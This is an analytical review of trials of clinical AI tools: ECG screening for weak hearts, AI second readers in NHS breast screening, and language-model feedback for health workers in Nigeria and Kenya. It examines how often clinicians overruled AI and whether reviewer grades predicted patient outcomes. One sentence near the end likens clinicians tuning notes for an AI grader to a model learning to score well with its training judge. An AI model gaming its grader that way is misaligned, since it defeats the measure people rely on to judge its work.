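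TechTarget also describes a man who came to a New York emergency department in February 2025 with worsening breathlessness after exposure to wildfire smoke. His laboratory tests looked normal, and the doctors diagnosed an asthma flare-up and sent him home. EchoNext later flagged his ECG, an echocardiogram showed a weakened heart, and he eventually had a successful transplant. The case illustrates the sequence well, but one success is weak evidence of how often it happens, and the people telling such stories have a stake in them. NewYork-Presbyterian discloses that Columbia has applied for a patent on the algorithm, and the researcher who led the work founded the company that now sells it.

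Randomised trials give a better idea of what happens in ordinary wards. The newest completed trial, reported in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025), covered 13,631 inpatients treated by non-cardiologists at a teaching hospital in Taiwan. An AI read all their ECGs for signs of an ejection fraction of 50% or less. For half the patients, chosen by medical record number, the doctor received an alert if the AI rated the patient high-risk. Doctors received no alerts for the other half. In both groups, the doctor decided whether to order an echocardiogram.

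Within 30 days, doctors had newly diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 1.5% of the patients in the alert group and 1.1% of the others. They had done so without more scans, since 17.1% and 17.3% had an echocardiogram. Among the patients whom the AI had rated high-risk, the difference was clearer:

| Patients rated high-risk by the AI | Doctor received an alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Number of patients | 629 | 583 |
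| Had an echocardiogram | 231 (37%) | 248 (43%) |
| Low ejection fraction found on the scan | 79 (34% of those scanned) | 50 (20% of those scanned) |

The alert seems to have changed which high-risk patients doctors scanned, possibly because the doctors asked for advice, though it did not lead them to scan more. In an unplanned analysis, Tsai and colleagues found that 29.3% of the high-risk patients in the alert group had a cardiology consultation, compared with 23.5% of those without an alert. This fits the idea that the AI found a small group at high risk, doctors who knew the patients chose which of them to scan, and the ultrasound settled the diagnosis.

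In the trial, the AI's flag went to a doctor who could ignore it, so the trial didn't test what would happen if every flagged patient had an echocardiogram. In the alert group, 398 of the 629 flagged patients had no scan. If low ejection fraction was even half as common among them as among the patients who were scanned, about 70 people went without a diagnosis that an automatic scan would have provided. The doctors may have had good reasons in many cases, for example if a patient was dying of something else. But the trial can't show how many of these decisions were sensible, because it has no scan results for these patients.

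The larger gap in the evidence concerns patients the AI did not flag. In earlier testing at the threshold in use, the AI detected 72.4% of low ejection fractions, so it would miss more than a quarter of them. Among the 6,211 low-risk patients in the alert group, access to the AI's reports made no significant difference to how many diagnoses doctors made. A patient whom the AI wrongly cleared could get an echocardiogram only if a doctor had another reason to order one. If hospitals came to rely on the AI to select patients, doctors might look for such reasons less often.

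Detection also improved outside Taiwan. *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) pooled this trial with a larger American one and a smaller one among pregnant women and new mothers in Nigeria. Across 37,467 people, access to the AI increased new diagnoses by about 36% (95% confidence interval, 12% to 64%). Doctors would need to screen about 204 patients to find one additional case. In the American and Taiwanese trials together, the number of echocardiograms barely changed.

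The Nigerian trial adds little to the case for the AI, because every woman in the AI group had an echocardiogram at the start, and those echocardiograms alone could have found more disease. Ahmed and colleagues call the certainty of the evidence on detection high in their text but rate it low in their formal assessment, partly because doctors knew which patients had alerts and partly because the trials differed widely. The low rating seems fairer for the exact size of the effect. The finding that the AI helps doctors detect more weak hearts is fairly secure, because two large trials in different countries had this result and an ultrasound confirmed each diagnosis.

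*Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools*, a 2026 review, reports earlier detection in trials but no improvement in deaths, hospital admissions for heart failure or the number of patients who started recommended drugs. The reviewers advise against widespread use until larger trials with longer follow-up are complete.

The lack of an effect on deaths is weak evidence that the AI doesn't help. In the Taiwanese trial, the alert led to roughly 30 additional diagnoses among 6,840 patients, and about 300 of the 6,840 died within 30 days. Drugs for a weak heart could hardly have saved enough of the 30 additional people diagnosed to change the number of deaths noticeably within a month. The lack of an effect on treatment is more worrying, because a diagnosis can't extend a patient's life if the doctor does nothing differently. When Ahmed and colleagues updated their search in September 2026, two more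 trials were under way, and neither had reported results.

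## What clinicians catch and what they wrongly overrule: breast screening in the NHS

In the Taiwanese trial, doctors left 398 flagged patients unscanned, and nobody can say how often they were right. In breast screening, researchers can check who was right when clinicians overruled an AI. Screening services keep the scans, and cancer records show years later which women had the disease, whatever the readers thought at the time.

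### Two readers and a panel

The UK's National Health Service (NHS) invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every three years. Two trained readers, usually radiologists, each decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they disagree, the mammogram goes to arbitration, a further reading that determines the final decision. Some centres also use arbitration when both readers want to recall the woman.

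Arbitration is a check based on expert opinion, and it decides which women get the further tests that could show whether that opinion was right. A woman the panel recalls has more imaging and possibly a biopsy. A woman it doesn't recall has no further tests until she develops symptoms or her next screening is due.

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested what happens when an AI replaces one of the two readers. Google built the AI and employs many of the researchers, though public money funded the study. The researchers used scans of 50,000 women from two London centres, mostly from 2016, and excluded about 4,400 women, nearly all because the AI could not process their scans. Of the remaining 45,602 women, 723 were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. The NHS had found 352 of these cancers at the original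 screening. Another 136 were interval cancers, diagnosed after a negative screening and before the next one was due, and 235 were found at the next screening round.

The researchers paired the original first reader's decision either with the original second reader's or with the AI's. Whenever a centre's rules called for arbitration, two of 22 NHS readers looked at the scan together and made a new decision. There were 8,732 of these arbitrations. The arbitrating readers could see the woman's previous mammogram if she had one, the human readers' opinions and any boxes the AI had drawn around suspicious areas.

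After arbitration, the human-AI pairs had a sensitivity of 49.2% and a specificity of 96.8%, compared with 48.0% and 96.5% for the human pairs. The AI met the researchers' preset criterion for non-inferiority, which was to rule out a loss of more than five percentage points on either measure. They estimated that readers would spend about 40% less time on scans, even with 50% more arbitrations.

A sensitivity of about half looks poor only because the count includes cancers that nobody found at the original screening. Leaving those out would overstate the human readers' sensitivity. For example, in the Danish study *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, an AI found fewer of the cancers detected at screening than radiologists did, but about three times as many interval cancers.

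### How the AI's lead disappeared

Arbitration made a large difference that the overall result does not show. The table gives the number of cancers that at least one reader wanted to recall and the number still marked for recall after the panel's decision. These counts are calculated from the percentages that Warren and colleagues report.

| | Two humans, before the panel | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before the panel | Human and AI, after |
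|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at the original screening (352) | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Interval cancers (136) | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| Next-round cancers (235) | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| All cancers (723) | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

Before arbitration, the human-AI pairs had flagged 70 more cancers than the human pairs, but the arbitration panels reduced that lead to nine. Nearly all of the initial lead had come from interval and next-round cancers, where earlier detection would matter most.

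The top row favours the human pairs, because the original readers had to flag these 352 cancers for the NHS to find them. It also shows how much panels vary. The study's panels, given only human opinions, rejected 26 cancers that the NHS had recalled and diagnosed.

A companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), compared the same AI, working alone, with the first human reader on scans from 115,973 women at five screening services. The AI flagged 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women and the human reader 7.54. The AI also flagged a quarter of the interval cancers. It marked 6.5% of all women for recall, compared with 5.5% for the reader.

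Kelly and colleagues also estimated that replacing one of the two readers with the AI would raise detection by 17.7% or 20.2%, depending on the centre's arbitration rules, before any panel reviewed the cases. When Warren and colleagues included real panels, detection rose by less than 3%, which was not statistically significant. A screening service that bought the AI because of the estimate would have expected several times the benefit it was likely to get.

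### The 93 overruled cancers

The AI had recommended recall for 93 of the women with cancer whom the panels decided not to recall. The NHS had found 13 of these cancers at the original screening, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were next-round cancers. Google's own account, *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026), describes the panels as having "mistakenly overruled" the AI. All 93 women did have cancer, but that doesn't mean the AI had given the panels a good reason to recall them.

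Experts outside the study marked the true position of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women. In 24 of them, the AI boxed the cancer and nothing else. In 20, it boxed the cancer but also areas without cancer. Four women had more than one cancer, and the AI marked one and missed another. In the remaining 36, it did not correctly mark the cancer.

When the AI drew its box in the wrong place, a reader who saw healthy tissue inside it was right to reject that finding. If the panel had recalled the woman anyway, the follow-up tests might have concentrated on the wrong spot. The main analysis still credits the AI in these cases because it counts any recall of a woman with cancer as correct. If the AI is credited only when it marked the cancer itself, its sensitivity for interval cancers falls from 27% to 16%.

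The readers were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the 93 cases, compared with 48% of all the scans they arbitrated with the AI. The boxes came without a score or an explanation, so a panel couldn't tell whether the AI's score was very high or only just above the threshold. That difference should have affected how much weight the panel gave the AI's assessment.

The AI analyses only the four current images, but the readers could also compare them with those from the previous round. An area that looks the same as it did three years earlier is less likely to be cancer. About 75% of the 93 women had earlier images, compared with about half of all the women whose scans went to arbitration with the AI. Where earlier images were available, the readers said these had changed their decision in 66% of the overruled cases, only slightly more than the 60% among all arbitrations with the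 AI.

The 93 cases don't show that earlier images mislead readers in general, because they include only cases in which the readers were wrong. Kelly and colleagues' results suggest that the images help. At a woman's first screening, when there are no earlier images to compare, the AI recalled 7.1% of women and the first reader 11.8%, and the AI detected at least as many cancers. At later screenings, the AI detected more cancers but also recalled more women than the human readers. Much of the readers' skill at avoiding false alarms may therefore come from the earlier images. If so, an AI that could use them would remove part of the reason for having the panel.

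### What the panels were able to recognise

The AI also flagged 3,124 women who did not have cancer, and the panels correctly overruled it for 2,307 of them. If the panels had accepted every flag they overruled, they would have recalled 2,400 more women, about one in 26 of whom had cancer, compared with about one in five among the study's ordinary recalls. Recalling everyone the AI flagged would have raised the recall rate from 3.9% to about 9%, so a service could not drop the panel and keep using this AI at this setting.

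A panel could remove most false alarms by rejecting most flags, so it is useful only if it rejects false alarms more often than cancers. The panels overruled 74% of the false alarms. Of the cancers that the NHS had found at the original screening, the AI flagged roughly 320, and the panels overruled only 13, or 4%. By Warren and colleagues' figures, the AI also flagged about 105 interval and next-round cancers. The panels overruled 80 of those, or 76%, which is about the same rate as for false alarms.

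So when the AI flagged a cancer that the original screening had missed, the panel was about as likely to reject it as a flag on a healthy woman, which made the panel's opinion almost useless as a check for these women. The panel accepted the cancers that clinicians could recognise but rejected most of the additional ones the AI had found.

Distrust of computers does not seem to be the main reason the panels dropped cancers the AI had flagged. When both readers were human, at least one of them had flagged 51 interval or next-round cancers, and the panels dropped 30 (59%). They also dropped about 60% of the false alarms. The panels were no better at recognising these cancers when a colleague had flagged them than when the AI had. They rejected the AI's flags more often than their colleagues', but the rates are not quite comparable, because at one centre scans that both readers wanted to recall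 never went to a panel.

The result follows partly from how the categories are defined. A cancer counts as interval or next-round because clinicians did not find it at the original screening, and other clinicians looking at the same images will tend to miss it too. The same kind of shared error limits a panel of doctors reading one file. A hospital should expect a similar result whenever it asks weaker readers to confirm a stronger reader's findings, because the stronger reader has most to offer in the cases the others can't see.

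Changing the AI's threshold would change how many false alarms the panels handle, but the right threshold changes over time. When Kelly and colleagues ran the AI in the background at 12 screening sites in 2023 and 2024, using a threshold chosen on scans from around 2016, it flagged 11% to 12% of women for recall. The first human readers recalled 4% to 5%. The researchers reset the threshold after about two weeks, but at one of the two services the AI still flagged 10%.

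### Whether a recall would have found the cancer

The 93 women are an upper limit on the harm from overruling this AI, because a recall doesn't guarantee a diagnosis. The tumour may be too small to find, or may not yet exist. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) gave three Swiss and German radiologists the screening scans of 119 women who later had interval cancers, mixed with normal scans. Although the radiologists knew there were cancers to find, they saw grounds for further tests in only 37 of the 119 women. At the original screenings, clinicians had discussed 31 of the women at a consensus meeting and investigated 16 of those 31 further without finding cancer.

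Something similar happened in Norway, where Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025) ran an AI over 17 years of scans for *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*. The 1% it rated most suspicious included 147 scans from women who later had interval cancers. Radiologists had also found 21 of these scans suspicious and recalled the women at the time, but further tests wrongly cleared them.

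Most of the AI's suggestions were new to the radiologists, though. When Hovda and colleagues widened the group to the most suspicious 3%, the group included 344 interval cancers, and both radiologists had given 226 of them the lowest suspicion score. Some of those cancers must have been detectable, but nobody can say how many because the women had no further tests at the time.

### When radiologists do gain from an AI

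Clinicians can recognise some of the cancers they missed when an AI flags the scans. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on the use of a different AI as an extra reader in live screening in Aberdeen in 2023. Two people read each scan as usual, with arbitration where necessary, before anyone saw the AI's result. Among 10,889 women, the AI flagged 1,345 whom the ordinary process would not have recalled. Reviewers looked at these scans again, recalled 55 of the women and found 11 cancers, which raised the number detected by about 10%.

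An arbitration panel had already considered four of the 11 cancers and decided not to recall the women. One in five of the women whom the reviewers recalled had cancer, so the reviewers chose which flags to act on far better than chance. They rejected the other 1,290 flags, over half of them because the scan had not changed since the previous round. Most of the reviews took 30 seconds or less. De Vries and colleagues do not yet have the three-year follow-up, so they don't know how many of the 1,290 women had a cancer that the AI had picked up. Four employees of the companies behind the AI co-wrote the paper, although the team analysed the data separately from the vendor.

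A much larger German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, also used an AI to warn radiologists about scans they had judged normal. The radiologists accepted 1,077 warnings, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Like the Aberdeen figures, this count leaves out cancers among the warnings that radiologists rejected.

The strongest evidence that radiologists do better with an AI comes from a randomised trial in Sweden, which assigned about 106,000 women to either standard double reading or screening with AI (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). The AI sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and highlighted suspicious areas. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and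 specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This 12% reduction was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The counts in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) help to explain why sensitivity improved more clearly. Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening with AI (338 against 262), but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, sensitivity with AI would still have been 78.4%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from additional cancers found at screening, without a matching drop in interval cancers. Many of these additional cancers would probably have been found at a later round, and some might never have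 caused harm.

The Swedish trial shows that AI helps radiologists, but it doesn't show whether radiologists improve on the AI's judgement, because at least one radiologist read every scan and there was no AI-only group for comparison. The gain could have occurred even if the radiologists discarded some of the AI's correct findings, as the NHS panels did.

The Swedish radiologists may have gained more from an AI than the London panels did for several reasons. They used a different AI, and they used it in live screening. Their AI also assigned two radiologists to the riskiest scans and marked suspicious areas for them as they read, whereas the London panels received the AI's reading as a dissenting opinion to accept or overrule. Comparing two such different studies can't show which of these differences mattered.

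A new British trial, EDITH, will compare some of these arrangements directly. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* reports that recruitment has begun in Cambridge and that the trial will include nearly 700,000 women over three years. According to the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*, each centre will use one AI tool and try all three procedures: ordinary double reading, AI that looks for cancers after an expert has read the scan, and AI that rates the scan before the experts see it. LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI* reports that NHS staff will make all the clinical decisions. EDITH therefore won't test an AI that can recall a woman over a panel's objection.

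### From mammograms to other diagnoses

The London study gives some support to both sides of the dispute between the professional bodies and Emanuel and colleagues. Reviewers removed thousands of false alarms, partly by using information the AI did not have, but they also removed most of the AI's advantage on the cancers where it outperformed them. Both effects could well occur in other fields, but their relative size depends on features of breast screening that much of medicine lacks.

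Very few of the women screened have cancer. Of the 8,732 scans that went to arbitration, 8,148 came from women without it, so a reviewer who rejected most flags was usually right. In an emergency department, where many more patients are seriously ill, a reviewer with the same habit would reject correct diagnoses far more often.

The readers also never met the women, so the study can't test the value of what a physician learns at the bedside. The nearest equivalent in London was the earlier mammograms, which a developer could give to the AI fairly easily. Giving a model everything a physician notices in a consultation would be much harder.

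The AI also communicated in an unusually limited way, by drawing boxes. A language model can explain why it suspects a disease and answer a sceptical doctor's questions, which might help reviewers recognise its correct answers but might also persuade them to accept wrong ones.

Finally, general medicine rarely has the records needed to repeat this count. The London researchers could count the 93 cancers because they had 39 months of follow-up on women who came back for screening and biopsy results for those with cancer. In the Boston study of AMIE, the final diagnosis was often the treating clinician's own conclusion, so the charts could hardly have shown where a clinician had wrongly overruled the model.

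## When reviewers approve and patients do no better: trials in Nigeria and Kenya

Researchers who lack cancer records like those in London usually ask experts to grade care from consultation notes. These grades measure quality only if the plans that experts prefer are also better for patients. Two studies of primary care in Africa collected both expert grades and evidence about the patients. In both studies, the experts thought that a language model had improved care, but the evidence about patients showed little or no improvement.

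### Four assessments of the same plans

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, studied 660 visits to two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Each patient first saw a community health worker with a three-year diploma, who wrote down a diagnosis and a plan for tests and treatment, received a language model's comments, and then revised the plan. Nobody carried out either version, because the patient then saw a physician who started over and provided the actual treatment.

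Researchers then offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not the physician had wanted them. After the results came back, the physician graded both of the health worker's plans without knowing which one the model had influenced. In the opening weeks, a software fault had shown physicians the unassisted plan first, so their grades cover only 450 later patients. Academic physicians from a university and a teaching hospital in Kano also graded the plans for 59 patients, using only the written record.

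In response to the model's comments, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, their diagnoses for 41% and their tests for 33%. In 95% of visits, they said the model had helped them provide better care. The table shows how much the plans improved on each of the four measures.

| Yardstick | Before feedback | Change after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Academic reviewers: plan contains an error (59 patients) | 63.4% | −15.8 points |
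| On-site physicians: plan contains an error (same 59 patients) | 93.2% | −3.6 points, not significant |
| On-site physicians: plan contains an error (450 patients) | 64.2% | −0.9 points, not significant |
| Plan omits a treatment that the physician prescribed (660 patients) | 65.6% | −1.4 points, borderline |
| Test results: wrong treatment for malaria, urinary infection or anaemia | 7.4% | −0.4 points, not significant |

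The on-site physicians saw a few small improvements. The share of plans that lacked a necessary medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points from 38%, and the share that lacked necessary care instructions fell by 2.2 points from 41%. But the diagnoses were no better, and useless tests rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients. In half of the cases, the physicians thought the two plans would do equal harm. In the rest, they preferred the assisted plan only slightly more often than the original.

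The laboratory results depend less on judgement than the physicians' grades do. The next table shows how many tests each plan included for patients who turned out to have each condition and for those who did not. Those without the condition include people who had no symptoms, whom the researchers assumed to be healthy.

| Patients | Health worker alone | Health worker after feedback | Physician |
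|---|---|---|---|
| 15 with malaria | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| 560 without malaria | 300 | 278 | 129 |
| 15 with a urinary infection | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 339 without one | 25 | 38 | 11 |
| 49 with anaemia | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 400 without anaemia | 37 | 60 | 16 |

With the feedback, health workers detected 20 of the 79 cases across the three conditions, instead of 19. They also planned 14 more tests for patients who didn't have the condition, because they added more tests for urinary infection and anaemia than they dropped for malaria. One malaria case was no longer detected because the health worker deleted the test and kept the drug, although the model's feedback was to "ensure the malaria RDT test is positive" before treating.

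The last column also shows why a plan that resembles the physician's isn't necessarily a good one. The physicians ordered far fewer unnecessary tests than the health workers, but they left 45 of the 49 patients with anaemia untested. A model that recommended the right test for those 45 would have made the health worker's plan less like the physician's.

### Why the academic reviewers saw more improvement

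Abaluck and colleagues chose the 59 patients because the on-site physician had rated the original plan as especially harmful or had rated the two plans very differently, so the fall of 15.8 points doesn't describe the average patient. But the on-site physicians graded the same 59 pairs of plans and found much less improvement. The choice of patients therefore can't explain why the two groups of doctors disagreed.

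Part of the disagreement may come from asking whether a plan contains any error. The on-site physicians found an error in 93% of the original plans for these patients, and a plan with two errors still contains one after the health worker corrects the other. Asking which plan would do less harm avoids this problem, but the two groups disagreed even more about that. The academic reviewers chose the assisted plan 25 percentage points more often than the original, while the on-site physicians chose it 7 points less often, a difference that could easily be chance. With only 59 patients, the size of the gap between the groups is uncertain, but a rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

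When the researchers read the cases, the differences seemed to come mainly from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model's comments led health workers to do more about it, and the academic reviewers expected more benefit to patients from this than the on-site physicians did. Abaluck and colleagues reproduce a sample reply about a woman with a painful leg joint and a blood pressure of 163/107. The model's instructions were to measure her pressure again and, if it stayed high, to treat it before giving her naproxen, a painkiller that can raise blood pressure further.

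That advice looks sensible and may be right, since the academic reviewers had more training and may have known more about the long-term risks. But the on-site physicians had talked to these patients. They may have thought that a patient's blood pressure had nothing to do with the reason for the visit, that the patient didn't see it as a priority, or that more aggressive treatment wouldn't succeed. The clinics had also told the model that high blood pressure was a low priority unless there were signs of a severe heart condition.

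The study shows that doctors who read the notes and doctors who met the patients can reach different verdicts on the same plans, but none of the four yardsticks can show which group was right about blood pressure. The laboratory tests covered other conditions, and the benefit of treating blood pressure is mostly a lower risk of strokes and heart attacks years later. For malaria, urinary infection and anaemia, which the tests did cover, the model hardly helped.

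### Following good and bad advice alike

Abaluck and colleagues wanted to see how well the health workers told good suggestions from bad ones, so they had GPT-5 sort the model's recommendations by whether each would bring the plan closer to the physician's. The model made 3.8 recommendations per patient, of which 53% would have brought the plan closer, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest had an unclear effect.

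By the paper's counts, the health workers followed 37% of the recommendations that would bring the plan closer to the physician's and 34% of those that would move it further away. They selected better among recommendations about general advice to patients, where 75% of those they followed would bring the plan closer to the physician's, compared with 57% of all those they received. Their choices about laboratory tests were hardly better than random.

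This measure treats the physician's plan as correct, although the anaemia results show it often wasn't, and it relies on a model judge to do the sorting. Both problems add noise, which could hide some of the health workers' skill at telling good advice from bad. Still, the health workers reported a mistake by the model in only 0.5% of visits. Having to write an explanation each time may have discouraged them from reporting more. In a survey at the end, just over half agreed that the model sometimes made errors.

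Even perfect judgement of the model's suggestions would not have helped much. *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues, preliminary results, September 2025) reports an average of 3.7 differences per patient between the health worker's original plan and the physician's. The model made a relevant suggestion about fewer than 10% of these differences, and the health workers acted on about 3%.

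The model may have failed to help because it had only the health worker's notes. To test this, Abaluck and colleagues replaced the health worker's description of each patient with the physician's and asked the model for new comments. Its recommendations about tests improved somewhat, but those about prescriptions barely changed. It still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's. Poor notes therefore explain only a small part of the failure.

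### A trial that followed patients

The Nigerian study can't show whether patients recover sooner, because nobody received the treatments the health workers planned. The Kenyan trial that Ranji cited, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), followed patients after enrolling 9,691 of them at 16 clinics that the company Penda Health runs in and around Nairobi. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who diagnose and treat patients after a three-year diploma, to work with or without a tool called AI Consult.

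AI Consult used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the patient's record as the clinical officer typed. It showed a green light if it found no problem, yellow for a minor issue and red for a critical one. The clinical officer could accept, change or ignore its suggestions, and could copy parts of them into the notes.

Six Kenyan family physicians graded the notes from 2,000 visits without knowing which clinical officers had used AI, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. They rated the AI group's diagnoses (odds ratio 1.74) and treatment plans (1.71) as more appropriate. An odds ratio of 1.7 means that if half of the other group's plans reached a given grade, about 63% of the AI group's plans would.

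The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and harmful events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants who didn't know which group each patient was in telephoned patients after 3 and 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of the 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of the 4,654 in the other group (2.0%).

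This outcome also depended on opinion. The same six physicians who graded the notes decided which events counted as treatment failures, and "missed diagnosis" and "inappropriate prescription" are both judgements about care. They worked from summaries that did not identify the group, so they couldn't deliberately favour one. But they could still have overlooked a failure that nobody had recognised, such as a serious disease that had not yet caused further symptoms.

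### Why the adjusted result points the other way

The raw figures show slightly more failures with AI. But after Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The likeliest explanation is that the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the clinic in Zimmerman, 1,088 patients were in the AI group and 401 in the other, while at the one in Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at the clinics where most patients are in the AI group, perhaps because patients there are sicker, AI will look worse than it is. An invented example with two clinics shows how far this can go:

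| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Failures at clinic A | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 24 of 400 (6%) |
| Failures at clinic B | 4 of 400 (1%) | 20 of 1,000 (2%) |
| Failures at both clinics | 54 of 1,400 (3.9%) | 44 of 1,400 (3.1%) |

At each clinic, failures are one percentage point less common with AI. In the combined figures, failures are more common with AI because most of the AI patients attended the clinic where treatment fails more often. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this distortion, so the adjusted figure from the Kenyan trial is the better guide. The adjustment also accounts for differences between clinical officers, some of whom may have had far more failures than others.

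The adjusted figure does not show that the tool worked, however, because its confidence interval runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, a range that includes no effect. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. The researchers also lost contact with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other. With only about 100 known failures in each group, a few more among the missing patients could have changed the estimate.

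### Red alerts and harmful suggestions

The panel of physicians also reviewed 1,000 cases in which AI Consult had raised a red alert. They rated its advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the officers' decision about whether to follow it was justified in only 284 cases.

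The panel, like the academic reviewers in Kano, worked from the record. If a clinical officer ignored an alert because of something he saw or heard but didn't type, his decision would look unjustified to the panel. So although the result suggests that clinical officers routinely dismissed good advice about serious problems, some of those dismissals may have been reasonable.

A review of an earlier version of the tool suggests that the staff also accepted bad advice. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians examine 1,469 visits made to the same clinics in 2024. Clinicians changed nothing in response to the tool in 62% of the visits. The reviewers considered its advice potentially harmful in 115 visits, and in 67 of those (58%) at least some of that advice reached the final notes. Follow-up found no patient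 harmed as a result.

The same reviewers rated 99% of the tool's advice as wholly or mostly in line with local guidelines. The advice for only 14 visits was not, so at least 101 of the 115 pieces of harmful advice must have been rated as in line with the guidelines. A hospital that checked the tool only for agreement with guidelines would have missed them.

### An earlier study with more impressive results

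Before the trial, Penda Health had tried the tool with about half of its clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics and relied mainly on reviewers. A panel of 108 physicians who did not know about the tool graded the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. OpenAI funded the study and employed some of the researchers.

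Korom and colleagues calculated that the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year at Penda alone. Only about 39% of patients answered a follow-up call. Of those who did, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The reviewers may have been partly responding to better notes. By the end of the study, the typical clinical note was about 600 characters long with AI and 490 without. The reviewers also often disagreed about what counted as an error, with kappas between 0.22 and 0.29. This alone wouldn't bias the grades toward either group, but it makes it easier for the quality of the writing to influence a grade.

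Clinicians also had a reason to clear the tool's red alerts. Penda recorded how often each clinician left one unresolved and told them how they ranked against their colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other group, where the tool ran in the background without showing its alerts. A clinician can sometimes clear an alert by treating the patient differently and sometimes by writing a fuller note, and a reviewer can't always tell which happened.

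When Korom and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to grade the notes, its grades showed 21.5% fewer treatment errors with AI, compared with 13% fewer in the physicians' grades. They suggest that this may be an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim for it. Clinicians who had spent weeks adjusting their notes to meet one language model's criteria might get higher marks from another, much as a model can learn to score well with the judge used in its training.

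Patients' reports can also mislead. Patients who received medicines the physicians judged inappropriate were less likely to seek further care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%). A patient who wanted an antibiotic may be satisfied with one he didn't need. A tool that led clinicians to prescribe fewer unnecessary antibiotics could therefore increase visits to other clinics, and counting those visits as failures would make the tool look worse for improving care.

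### What the missing benefit means

The Kenyan result is compatible with the reviewers being right. In the earlier study, reviewers found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without AI and 49% with it. If a serious mistake in the treatment plan doubles a patient's risk of treatment failure, and treatment fails for 20 in every 1,000 patients without the tool, that improvement would reduce the number to about 19. The trial could not have detected such a small difference, because Agweyu and colleagues had designed it to detect a fall from 20 to 10.

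The researchers cite simulations suggesting that a study would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, put the number at about 139,000 in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*. Many of the patients had illnesses that clear up on their own, so better decisions could do little to change their outcomes within two weeks.

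Fourteen days is also too short to show some benefits. NPR describes a four-month-old boy who came to a Nairobi clinic with a fever and a stuffy nose. AI Consult prompted the clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect. Without the alert, she said, he would have gone home. If his cold had then cleared up, his treatment would have counted as a success in the trial.

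Poor advice is a better explanation for the Nigerian result than rare or late outcomes. Nearly half of the model's recommendations did nothing to bring the plan closer to the physician's, and the model didn't mention most of the important gaps. Rare or late outcomes can't explain the result, because the on-site physicians compared two plans for the same patient and found errors in almost two thirds of the original plans. A large drop in the errors the physicians found would have shown up in the study, whose results rule out a reduction of more than about four percentage points.

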